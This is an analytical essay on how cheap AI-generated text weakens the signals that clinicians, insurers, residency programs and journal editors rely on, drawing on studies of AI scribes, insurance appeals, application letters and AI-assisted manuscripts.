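Insurers sometimes benefit from more diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more serious recorded conditions, so a detailed note can raise an insurer's income. The American Hospital Association cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The association represents hospitals and has an obvious interest in pointing to insurers' upcoding, but the figure shows that insurers, like providers, have an incentive to record more.

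### What the next clinician loses

Clinicians also judged a colleague's attention by the amount of detail in a note. A specific account of where the pain was and what made it worse suggested that someone had asked and thought about the answers. Pasted templates had already made long notes less trustworthy, but doctors could often recognize them. An AI scribe writes a specific, well-organized account of almost any conversation, so this kind of detail is now weaker evidence of the clinician's attention.

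Quality scores from the Wisconsin trial show that a note's style now reveals little about its accuracy. The nearly 8,000 notes were almost equally easy to read, averaging 4.99 out of 5 for comprehensibility (standard deviation 0.13), but their accuracy varied much more, averaging 4.44 (standard deviation 0.93). A language model seems to have scored the notes, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that mistakes in AI scribes' notes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors.

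The care itself may well have improved. In the Wisconsin trial, 35 percent of practitioners reported high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56 percent without it. In interviews, patients described their doctors as more attentive. Doctors who no longer type during the visit can look at the patient, though the note is now weaker evidence that they did.

But doctors do not always act on the problems recorded in their notes. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits at two Massachusetts hospital systems. AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than doctors or human scribes did. Yet in visits with an AI scribe, the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17 percent lower than in visits without a scribe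 during the same period.

Doctors may have used the AI for different kinds of patients, although the researchers matched the visits on social and medical characteristics. Doctors may notice less when they don't write the note themselves, but then visits with human scribes should show the same drop, and they showed no clear difference. The AI may also have recorded passing remarks about sleep or mood that needed no treatment. A colleague who reads the note later can't tell whether the doctor judged those symptoms mild or never noticed them in the note.

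## Appeals against health insurance denials

American insurers require doctors to get approval for many expensive treatments in advance, a process called prior authorization. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records and often a letter of medical necessity, which explains why the patient needs the treatment. The insurer can approve all or part of the request, or deny it. It can also deny a claim after the patient has received care, which may leave the patient with the bill.

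The letter matters because "medically necessary" is a loose standard. Medicare covers only "reasonable and necessary" care, and Ziegler explains in *AI-Generated Denials* that neither Congress nor the federal health department has issued a binding definition. This lets insurers consider a patient's circumstances, but a patient whose doctor argues well may get care that a similar patient does not.

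A doctor who disagrees with a denial can often discuss it with one of the insurer's doctors in a peer-to-peer call. The doctor or patient can also appeal in writing, and the insurer must then reconsider. If the insurer still refuses, privately insured patients can ask an independent third party to review the decision, and the insurer must accept the result, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. Federal rules limit this external review to denials based on medical necessity, so it does not help someone whose plan excludes the treatment.

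### How many people appeal

The best figures come from KFF, a health policy research organization. The table combines figures from its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The second report covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

| 2024 | Medicare Advantage (requests before care) | HealthCare.gov plans (in-network claims after care) |
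|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Appealed | about 470,000 (11.5% of denials) | about 263,000 (0.3% of denials) |
| Appeals that changed the decision | 80.7% | about a third |

The two columns describe different kinds of denial. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying in-network claims, only 5 percent concerned medical necessity, while 25 percent were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Patients often have nothing to dispute in an administrative denial. Medicare Advantage's 81 percent success rate is also not typical of appeals in general. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, 29 percent of appeals succeeded in 2022.

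In 2025, insurers still denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federal marketplaces, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The rate ranged from 2 to 25 percent among insurers, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*.

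People appeal more often when a denial matters to them. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, 21 percent said they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year, and about half of those had challenged the decision. The survey probably misses many small denials that people never noticed or soon forgot, and some respondents may have counted a phone call as a challenge.

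### An ordeal that sorts badly

The effort of appealing keeps the number of appeals down. If patients had appealed every denial in 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers would have had to reconsider 4.1 million decisions instead of 470,000. The effort could also mean that the people who appeal are those who need treatment most, but the reasons people give for not appealing suggest that this often isn't so. Many in the Commonwealth Fund survey thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to one or did not know whom to contact. Expecting an appeal to fail may reflect a weak case, but not knowing whom to contact has nothing to do with medical need.

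Serious illness can make it harder to appeal. Ziegler describes Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth Group, whose insurer stopped paying for a nursing facility when she could not walk unaided or speak more than a few words at a time. According to the complaint, she appealed, lost a day later, went home and soon had a fall that caused a severe brain bleed. Few people in her condition could write a persuasive appeal alone. *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* (Potter, 2026) describes Donald Grant, who got his surgery approved after sending an 11-page legal and medical appeal to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Grant may well have deserved approval, but many patients who could not write such an appeal may deserve it too.

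Patients also depend on their doctor's office to appeal denials. Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, says his practice appeals every denial (Collins 2026, *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization*). Rural hospitals often lack the staff to do the same.

Suppose a patient, or a doctor's office acting for the patient, decides whether to appeal the way people decide whether to sue, and appeals if the expected gain is greater than the burden. The numbers below are invented and are in units of well-being.

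| Patient | Benefit | Chance of winning | Expected gain | Burden by hand | Burden with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill, no help | 100 | 60% | 60 | 80 (gives up) | 20 (appeals) |
| Mildly ill, office appeals | 20 | 60% | 12 | 5 (appeals) | 1 (appeals) |
| Mildly ill, weak case, office appeals | 20 | 10% | 2 | 5 (gives up) | 1 (appeals) |

Without AI, only one of the three patients appeals, and that patient would gain a fifth as much as the seriously ill one. With AI, all three appeal. The average success rate falls from 60 to 43 percent, as can happen with self-filed lawsuits, even though the seriously ill patient now has a good chance of treatment. But AI helps the seriously ill patient only if they know they can appeal and are well enough to use it, or have someone to do it for them.

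### Why the 81 percent does not apply to other denials

Insurers reverse four in five of the denials that are appealed, but the rate might be different if everyone appealed. Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they have good reason to choose the ones they expect to win. They may also leave strong cases alone because they are ill or busy. The number of appeals and reversals is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

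In 2024, 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those denials at least in part, or about 9 percent of all denials. Based on these figures alone, if every denial had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the additional appeals had succeeded, to 98 percent, if all of them had.

A random sample of denials is more informative. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general estimated that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests denied by large Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate came from denials issued in one week of June 2019, so it is old, and it covers less than success on appeal does. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a required document, in which case the first decision may have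 been reasonable. Still, 13 percent of 4.1 million denials would be more than 500,000 wrongful denials a year, which is a serious problem even if the true rate is far below 81 percent.

*Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data in which patients won roughly half their appeals against five large insurers. Potter, a critic of the industry, calls appealing a coin flip. This is right for the patients who appealed, but others may have better or worse odds.

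### How AI writes an appeal

A patient using an AI letter service uploads the denial and any useful medical records. The service's language model drafts an appeal, which may draw on the plan's own documents and on clinical guidelines. Some services are free, and others usually charge $40 or $50, according to Jennifer Oliva, a law professor interviewed in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* (Rogin, Mufson and Immell). A model can also use arguments that have worked before. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose insurer requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned a similar denial, the model can reuse the regulator's wording.

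Doctors also have tools that help with the initial request. Collins describes Blue, a product developed by Bradford Bichey, a nose specialist in Indiana. It listens to the visit, and if someone mentions "United", it prepares a request that follows UnitedHealthcare's published criteria. For a nasal endoscopy, the request includes statements that a routine examination was not enough and that the procedure was not routine screening.

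Someone writing those sentences by hand had to know both the patient and the insurer's policy. Now that AI can write them, they are weaker evidence of the doctor's attention, like the detail in an AI scribe's note. But the reviewer can also compare the letter with the patient's records. Bichey says an appeal usually just points to something in the original request that the insurer missed. The quality of the prose then hardly matters, because the reviewer only has to look at the right paragraph.

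Bichey also says that better documentation has made peer-to-peer calls unnecessary for two years, but he is describing a product he developed. Success rates from companies that sell appeal letters deserve similar caution. A company that won 80 percent of its Medicare Advantage appeals would only match the average, and it might have turned away hopeless cases. To show that its letters help, it would have to compare their success rate with that of ordinary letters about similar denials.

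### The insurers' side

Insurers' costs are falling too. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 percent said they used AI for prior authorization (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*). The software can check a request against coverage rules, approve simple requests and summarize the rest for a human reviewer. UnitedHealth and Cigna told Healthcare Brew that they do not use AI to deny care (*The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*), but patients are suing both over denials they blame on algorithms. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary may steer a doctor toward a denial even when the doctor makes the final decision.

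Doctors often can't tell whether AI was involved in a denial. Yolanda Troublefield, a surgeon, told Collins about an insurer that refused to cover ear tubes for an eight-year-old with well-documented recurrent infections. She suspects that a language model read only the part of the note that described that day's infection as "acute", but a hurried person could have made the same mistake.

If both sides can respond at almost no cost, they may exchange more messages. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), covers a workshop it held with insurers, health systems, technology companies and others, where several participants described such "bot wars". PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 together. If AI halved both costs but requests took three rounds instead of one, the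 total would rise to $105. PHTI found no evidence so far that AI has reduced the average cost per claim after including the cost of the software.

### The case for cheaper appeals

More appeals could be worth the extra cost if they correct wrongful denials. Blau and Roberts (2026) found in *Delayed Cancer Treatment. Missed Medication* that the insurer Ambetter approved a colonoscopy for a patient in Iowa but denied the bowel preparation needed for it. An appeal letter that takes minutes to write seems a reasonable way to correct such a mistake.

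Easier appeals may also discourage wrongful denials. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep what they don't spend on care. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a treatment that costs $1,000. At the 2024 rates of appeal and reversal, it would pay about 9 percent of the time, saving an average of about $907 per denial before administrative costs. If half of patients appealed and the success rate stayed the same, the saving would fall to about $600.

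But the saving falls only if the people insurers deny file more appeals. Oliva fears that insurers could use AI to pick out patients who are unlikely to appeal, or who may die before an appeal ends, and deny their care. She gives no evidence that any insurer does this, but insurers have an incentive to do it as long as some patients find it much harder to appeal than others.

Some of the friction may also be worth keeping. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, and some workshop participants worried that AI-written justifications would raise approvals and spending. If a letter wins approval for useless treatment, other members pay for it through their premiums. The best outcome would be fewer mistaken denials. Optum Rx and Cleveland Clinic reported 88 percent fewer appeals in a narrow pilot of software that settles drug requests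 automatically, although the figure is their own.

### Rules that change what a letter is worth

Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage and Medicaid insurers 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven days to decide others. These deadlines apply to the first decision, so they don't guarantee a quick appeal. Insurers must also give a specific reason when they deny a request, which makes an appeal letter more useful because the patient or the software can answer the objection instead of guessing at it.

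Some states also restrict automated denials. Illinois, for example, lets only a qualified clinician deny care as medically unnecessary, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Medicare Advantage has a similar federal requirement. Under such rules, an insurer can let software approve a request but has to pay a clinician to refuse it, so receiving many good letters may lead it to approve more requests. The rules have this effect only if the clinician actually reads the file. State laws generally do not protect people in self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers insured through their jobs.

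### Has AI increased appeals?

The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, then barely changed in 2024. The number of appeals still grew in 2024, from roughly 370,000 to 470,000, because insurers denied more requests. Through 2024 there was no sign of a surge in appeals due to AI, although lawsuits by people without lawyers had already begun to climb.

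Evidence of a later surge is mostly anecdotal. Fawad Butt, a former insurance executive, told Healthcare Brew in 2025 that insurers faced a "deluge of appeals" from providers whose software "keeps appealing everything". Butt co-founded a company that sells AI agents to both sides, so he benefits if each feels it is falling behind. PHTI's description of "bot wars" is also based on participants' impressions, not counts. The roughly 50 percent success rate in the 2025 data is not comparable with the earlier 81 percent because it covers Medicaid and marketplace plans as well as Medicare Advantage.

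Insurers could settle much of this by publishing monthly counts of appeals by type of treatment, with separate counts for patients and doctors. To learn whether easier appeals help the patients who most need care, independent doctors could judge medical need in a random sample of denials from before and after an office adopts an AI tool, without knowing which ones were appealed. If AI has made the process fairer, medical need should be a stronger predictor of who appeals after the office adopts the tool than before.

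## Personal statements, reference letters and publication counts in medical careers

Before practicing independently, US medical graduates train in a hospital for several years, a stage called residency. They apply to many programs at once through ERAS, an online service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Faculty at each program decide whom to interview. They have never met most of the applicants, so they depend on the application documents.

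A medical degree, grades from hospital rotations and results on the national licensing exam all depend on how the applicant performed in front of examiners or supervisors. ChatGPT can help a student prepare for the exam but can't sit it for them. Personal statements and reference letters are written text, and publication lists are a record of it. Programs use all three to judge qualities that exams don't measure, such as motivation, character and interest in research.

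Between 74 and 78 percent of US program directors consider personal statements important when choosing whom to interview, according to *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, and directors of Canadian plastic surgery programs valued them about as much as medical school transcripts. Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation* that reference letters are among the top three factors in interview decisions. They expected letters to matter even more once Step 1, the first part of the licensing exam, became pass–fail. That change came in 2022, so programs lost a hard-to-fake score just before AI made statements and letters easy to produce.

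### Personal statements

Applicants in orthopedic surgery spent an average of 15 hours on their statements, and most had a physician mentor or adviser edit them, according to *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Generated and Human-Written Personal Statements in Emergency Medicine*. The time spent was some evidence of commitment to the specialty, but how polished a statement was depended partly on whether the applicant knew a doctor willing to help.

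ERAS also lets applicants write as many different statements as they like. Tailoring one to each of 40 programs, at an hour each, would take a working week, so a tailored statement used to suggest real interest in the program. AI can do the tailoring in minutes, as it did for job proposals on Freelancer.com.

The tests of whether selectors can spot AI-written statements are small. In the plastic surgery study, two former selectors read 11 real statements and 11 from ChatGPT, without knowing which were which. Someone guessing at random would get 16 or more of the 22 right about one time in 40, so a test this small can only detect readers who do much better than chance.

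Cumbo, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?*, ran 25 writing samples through three AI-text detectors. The detectors gave high AI scores to ChatGPT text and low scores to passages from classic literature, but both are easy to classify. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, a study of ear, nose and throat applicants, a detector rated one statement as 20 percent AI-generated although the applicant wrote it before tools like ChatGPT existed.

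Applicants probably use AI most often to improve a draft they wrote themselves, and this case may be even harder to judge. In mid-2024, AAMC's *Personal Statement* page still said that a statement must not be "the product of artificial intelligence". The current guidance, quoted in the American Medical Association's *How to use AI in residency applications?*, allows AI for "brainstorming, proofreading or editing" as long as the final version represents the applicant's own work. A detector measures only wording, so it can't test whether a statement meets that condition.

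If an applicant breaks the service's standards, AAMC sends a report to every program they apply to, in the current season and in future ones. This heavy penalty should deter applicants from lying about a degree, which a program can check. It does much less to deter them from submitting a personal statement written by a chatbot, since hardly anyone could prove it, and a program that relied on an AI detector could ruin an innocent applicant's career.

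The ear, nose and throat study also raises an argument for allowing AI. Students who come from poorer families or are the first in their family to attend college may have no one to edit their statements, and a free chatbot gives them some of the help that others get from a mentor. If so, statements would reflect applicants' connections less. The argument is plausible, but comparing how well AI and human statements read can't show whether programs choose better doctors.

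Some programs also use software to read the statements. The AAMC says that Thalamus, which makes software for reviewing applications, has AI that looks for certain characteristics in statements, starting with interest in an academic career. Thalamus does not use AI to score applications. Still, once applicants know what the software looks for, they can ask a chatbot to add it to their statements.

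### Reference letters

A reference letter should be harder to fake, because a senior doctor signs it and has a reputation to protect. Writing a detailed one also took time, and a busy doctor was more likely to spend it on a student who had impressed them. AI removes most of that work for the doctor too.

In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) had faculty at West Virginia University rate letters for residency candidates without telling them that AI had written some of the letters. The researchers grouped the candidates by a score the program had recorded before interviews.

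| Average rating | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional letters | 2.85 | 3.63 | 0.78 |
| AI letters | 4.17 | 4.13 | −0.04 |

Stronger candidates had a clear advantage with traditional letters but none with AI letters, which is very close to pooling. AI letters for weaker candidates did better than traditional letters for stronger ones, so a program that received a mixture would often favor the weaker candidate.

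The study comes from one medical school, and its results may overstate what readers would lose. If the pre-interview score drew partly on the original letters, that would explain some of the match between them. A conscientious doctor would also correct an AI draft that overpraised a mediocre student.

Letters were already an imprecise signal before AI. Morales-Ramirez and colleagues note that readers often disagree about the same letter, and that standardized forms have only partly solved this. In *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation*, Saudek, Treat and colleagues (2020) designed a scoring sheet for pediatric letters that included sections on the applicant's abilities and the phrases used. Readers who treat stock phrases as evidence are easy to mislead, because a chatbot can supply any phrase on request.

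### Letters to the editor

Programs can see from a list of publications that editors and reviewers accepted the applicant's work. Publications are also easy to count, but a count gives a two-paragraph comment the same weight as a clinical trial. Applicants were listing more publications each year well before ChatGPT, especially in competitive specialties, so AI did not start the increase. Evidence on how much AI has added to applicants' lists is thin, but there is better evidence on two kinds of publication that have become very easy to produce.

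A letter to the editor is a short comment on a paper that the journal has published. Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, says that a letter used to signal real engagement because the writer had taken time to analyze the original data. Medical trainees also wrote letters to learn how to criticize research. Now anyone can paste an abstract into a chatbot and ask for faults. The chatbot will usually offer one, such as a wide confidence interval, whether or not it matters in that study.

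Carlos Chaccour, a malaria researcher, received one of these letters in 2025 about a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to McGill University, the letter's author claimed that he had overlooked a study showing that mosquitoes become resistant. The study was his own and did not show that. The letter's author had published no letters before 2025, then published 84 that year on 58 topics. Another author published 234 letters in 2024, more than four a week, after none the year before.

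In *Robot pen pals*, a November 2025 preprint, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues examined more than 730,000 letters listed since 2005 in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The yearly number jumped in 2013, when the indexing changed; in 2020, with the pandemic; and in 2023. A small group of authors went from the bottom 5 percent of letter writers before 2023 to the top 5 percent afterward. They were about 3 percent of active authors but wrote 22 percent of the letters. *Pandora's Box* (2026) puts their total at 175 letters in the *Lancet* and 122 in the *New England Journal*. Most of their gains came from displacing other letter writers.

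The researchers picked these authors because their output had grown unusually fast, so the group's rise in the rankings is less surprising than it sounds. Pandey takes a more convincing figure from *Science*, which is that the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of letter writing rose by 376 percent after AI tools became popular. Neither figure shows which letters a chatbot wrote, and a few people produced letters in bulk without one. In July 2023, Retraction Watch profiled an author with more than 500 in a year. But AI is the most likely reason that so many newcomers could suddenly write letters in bulk.

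*Neurosurgical Review* paused letters for a time and in early 2025 retracted 129 letters and commentaries that it suspected were mass-produced with undeclared AI. Pandey suggests that journals look more closely at anyone who publishes ten letters a year, but warns that honest statisticians and trainees may also reach that number. He also wants publishers to label letters clearly in their records, because databases sometimes list them as full research papers. Clear labels would reduce the reward for writing letters, at least where employers and residency programs read them.

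### Papers from a public health survey

The second kind of low-effort publication looks much more like research. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from around 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. The latest round covers more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data. A paper using NHANES was once a sign that its authors could frame a medical question, assemble the right data and analyze them. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, adds that such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility.

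Free software can now extract the data, and a language model can write the analysis code and the text, so an author only needs to choose a possible cause and a disease. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers published over a decade that linked one factor to one health condition.

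| Year | Formulaic NHANES papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 (yearly average) | 4 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to October 9 | 190 |

ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to account for most of that year's 33 papers. The increase more likely began with data-extraction software and with paper mills, which sell ready-made manuscripts. AI may well have sped it up, but the counts don't show which papers used AI.

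Many of these papers may report coincidences. Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs. If a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold, more than 12,000 would look statistically significant even if no two variables were related. Depression shows how this works in practice. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each reported a significant link between depression and some factor, from vitamin D to pesticide exposure. They then treated the 28 results as a single set of tests. The method they used ranks the *m* results by p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce each one, and the result in place *i* passes if

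p ≤ (*i*/*m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

The sum is about 3.93 for 28 results, so the thirteenth-smallest p-value had to be below about 0.006. Only 13 of the 28 results passed. A link that failed may still be real, but the problem may be worse than this count suggests, because researchers seldom publish the factors that showed no link.

Some authors also used only some of the available years of data. Two papers tested whether the same measure of inflammation was associated with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Unless authors explain such a choice, a reader can't tell whether they tried several periods and kept the one with the best result.

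Few of these papers came from American residency applicants, since 292 of the 316 published between 2021 and 2024 had a lead author based in China. But other public data have attracted similar work. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) found nine health datasets, including NHANES, with far more papers than earlier trends predicted. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these datasets in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. American authors published roughly 2,400 more of these papers in 2025 than in 2022, and nearly half of the increase used TriNetX, a network of hospital records. Students and residents may have written many of them, but the study does not record authors' career stage. Not all the extra papers are bad, since better tools also help people with good questions.

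Publishers responded by asking for evidence that authors cannot download. In May 2025 Frontiers, which had published 22 percent of the 341 papers, began to require new experimental validation or data from the authors' own institution. By September it had rejected 1,382 NHANES submissions, according to its statement *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025). A year later 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, reported that in one year Frontiers had rejected more than 12,000 papers built on simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them from NHANES. PLOS, another large publisher, tightened its standards for the research question and the age of the data. The editor of its largest journal said that the rejection rate for such papers rose from 40 to 94 percent.

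These rules should stop most mass production of papers, but they also stop students with a good question and no laboratory, whom open data were supposed to help. The *Journal of Global Health* instead requires authors to explain how they ruled out false positives and to say how many papers they have recently published from such datasets. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, says in NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* that checklists like this take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work". They should take less time for authors who did the analysis properly, provided that editors read the answers instead of only checking that every question has one.

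### What programs can use instead

There is little direct evidence that residency programs have changed how they choose applicants because of AI. For the 2027 season, however, ERAS has reorganized how applicants list scholarly work and introduced standardized evaluations in some specialties, according to Med School Insiders' *2027 ERAS Residency Application Changes*. Separating papers from other entries should make it harder for applicants to pad their totals, but it doesn't show how good the papers are.

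Programs could rely more on exams. Step 2, which tests clinical knowledge, still gives a numerical score, and applicants cannot use AI to take it for them. But programs read personal statements partly because grades and scores predict clinical performance poorly. Giving scores more weight would hurt applicants who would make good doctors but test badly, or who had to work while their classmates studied.

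Interviews can expose applicants who can't explain a paper they list, but they come too late to solve the main problem, because programs use the documents to decide whom to interview. Many interviews also take place by video, and both students and programs find it harder to judge whether they suit each other that way.

In many specialties, ERAS also lets applicants mark a limited number of programs they particularly want. These preference signals should remain informative even if AI makes writing easy, because marking one program means giving up the chance to mark another. They indicate interest but not ability, and students without a good adviser may waste them on programs that were never likely to interview them.

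A letter from someone the program director knows probably also keeps its value, because a referee who exaggerates may not be believed next time. Directors may come to trust these letters more and letters from strangers less, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories. That change would hurt good applicants whose teachers the director has never heard of, including many graduates of foreign medical schools. Some of these graduates write English as a second language and could gain a lot from AI's help with a personal statement, but it will help them little if directors stop believing statements.

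## Polished manuscripts at journals and preprint servers

Residency programs that count an applicant's publications trust that journals have judged the work. But editors are short of time too, and they reject many manuscripts without checking the data or the argument in detail. They have long used the quality of the writing to help decide which manuscripts to read more closely.

### From submission to review

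Many researchers first post a paper on a preprint server, a public archive that does not send papers out for review. They usually also submit it to a journal. The largest servers include arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at *Organization Science*, a management journal its authors edit. A managing editor checks for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor, who covers a broad area, then decides whether the paper is worth pursuing. If it is, a senior editor who knows the topic better either rejects it or sends it to outside reviewers. Rejection before outside review is called a desk rejection. If the reviewers' reports are good enough, the editor invites the paper's authors to revise and resubmit it.

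Prose probably matters most during an editor's first screening, when a generalist has to judge a paper quickly. An author who has spent years refining an idea can usually describe it precisely, so precise writing has been a rough sign of care. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language edit and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. The edit may also have made the papers' contributions easier to see, so the economists were not necessarily rewarding polish for its own sake.

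### Complex prose before and after AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how AI has changed this clue. The study covers 2.1 million preprints posted on the three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording between the originals and the rewrites to flag later abstracts that AI had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an AI user from that author's first flagged paper onward.

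After adopting AI, authors posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not adopted it, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. Across groups of authors, the increase ranged from 23.7 percent for those on arXiv with names classed as Caucasian who worked in English-speaking countries to 89.3 percent for those on bioRxiv with Asian names who worked in Asia.

To measure how complex the prose was, the researchers reversed the sign of a standard readability score:

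Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12, which counts as much more complex. The formula does not account for what the words mean.

Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. An editor who took complex prose as a good sign would therefore have been right, on average, about papers written without AI and wrong about AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

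The results cover only early chatbots, which wrote much worse than current ones, because the data end in June 2024. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. The oldest preprints date from the start of 2023, so even they had only 18 months to get through review, and a good paper at a slow journal counted as unpublished. The ICLR scores avoid that problem, but some reviewers may have disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot's, however good the science was.

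Authors also chose whether to use AI, and those with weaker papers or more pressure to publish may have been quicker to adopt it. Because adoption is measured by flagged papers, someone who starts writing more papers is more likely to be counted as an adopter. Adoption and output could therefore rise together even if AI saved no time. The researchers make no causal claim.

### What happened at one journal

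Gartenberg and colleagues could see what editors do with the extra papers, which preprint data cannot show. They used nearly 7,000 first submissions made to *Organization Science* since January 2021 and scored the abstracts with Pangram, the AI-text detector that Shah and Levy used on legal complaints.

Submissions were 42 percent higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT, so the comparison may understate the rise. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI text account for all of the growth. The average abstract was 1.28 standard deviations less readable on the Flesch scale in January 2026 than in January 2021. Heavily AI-written abstracts were better in some other ways, with fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specifics.

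| Estimated AI writing in the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors desk-rejected 62 percent of papers above the 30 percent mark, compared with 43 percent below it. (The article reports a gap of nearly 30 percentage points, but its counts give 19.) So the editors were still telling many weak papers from strong ones, probably without recognizing the AI text. But the screening takes a lot of their time, and the journal has had to add editors to do it. They handled about 32 of the most heavily AI-written papers for each one they invited back, compared with about eight of the papers with the least AI text.

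The higher rejection rate does not mean that AI made those papers worse. When the online appendix to *More Versus Better* compares papers by the same first author, moving from no AI text to all AI text raises the chance of desk rejection by 5.5 percentage points, down from 25 points when the comparison includes different authors. The smaller estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though an effect as large as 17 points would also fit the data. Readability still fell by about one standard deviation when the same author used AI heavily.

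Thiel (2026), in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*, attributes the effect on rejection entirely to which authors use AI heavily. Given the uncertainty, "mostly" would be safer than "entirely". The point matters for editors because, if the detector score mainly identifies authors whose papers would have failed anyway, it will stop doing so once stronger authors use AI just as heavily.

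Kusumegi and colleagues treat hard-to-read abstracts as a traditional sign of merit, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat them as bad writing. Editors at *Organization Science* desk-rejected more readable papers slightly less often, by 2 or 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of readability. Editors in different fields may have different tastes. Both studies found that AI-assisted abstracts are harder to read, and that the hardest to read among them do not impress reviewers.

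### Submissions across the industry

*Organization Science* is not unusual. Josh Dahl, who runs Silverchair's submission system, ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that desk rejections on the system grew by 72 percent between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions grew by 43 percent. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17 percent, so most of the additional papers did not get into the journals that considered them.

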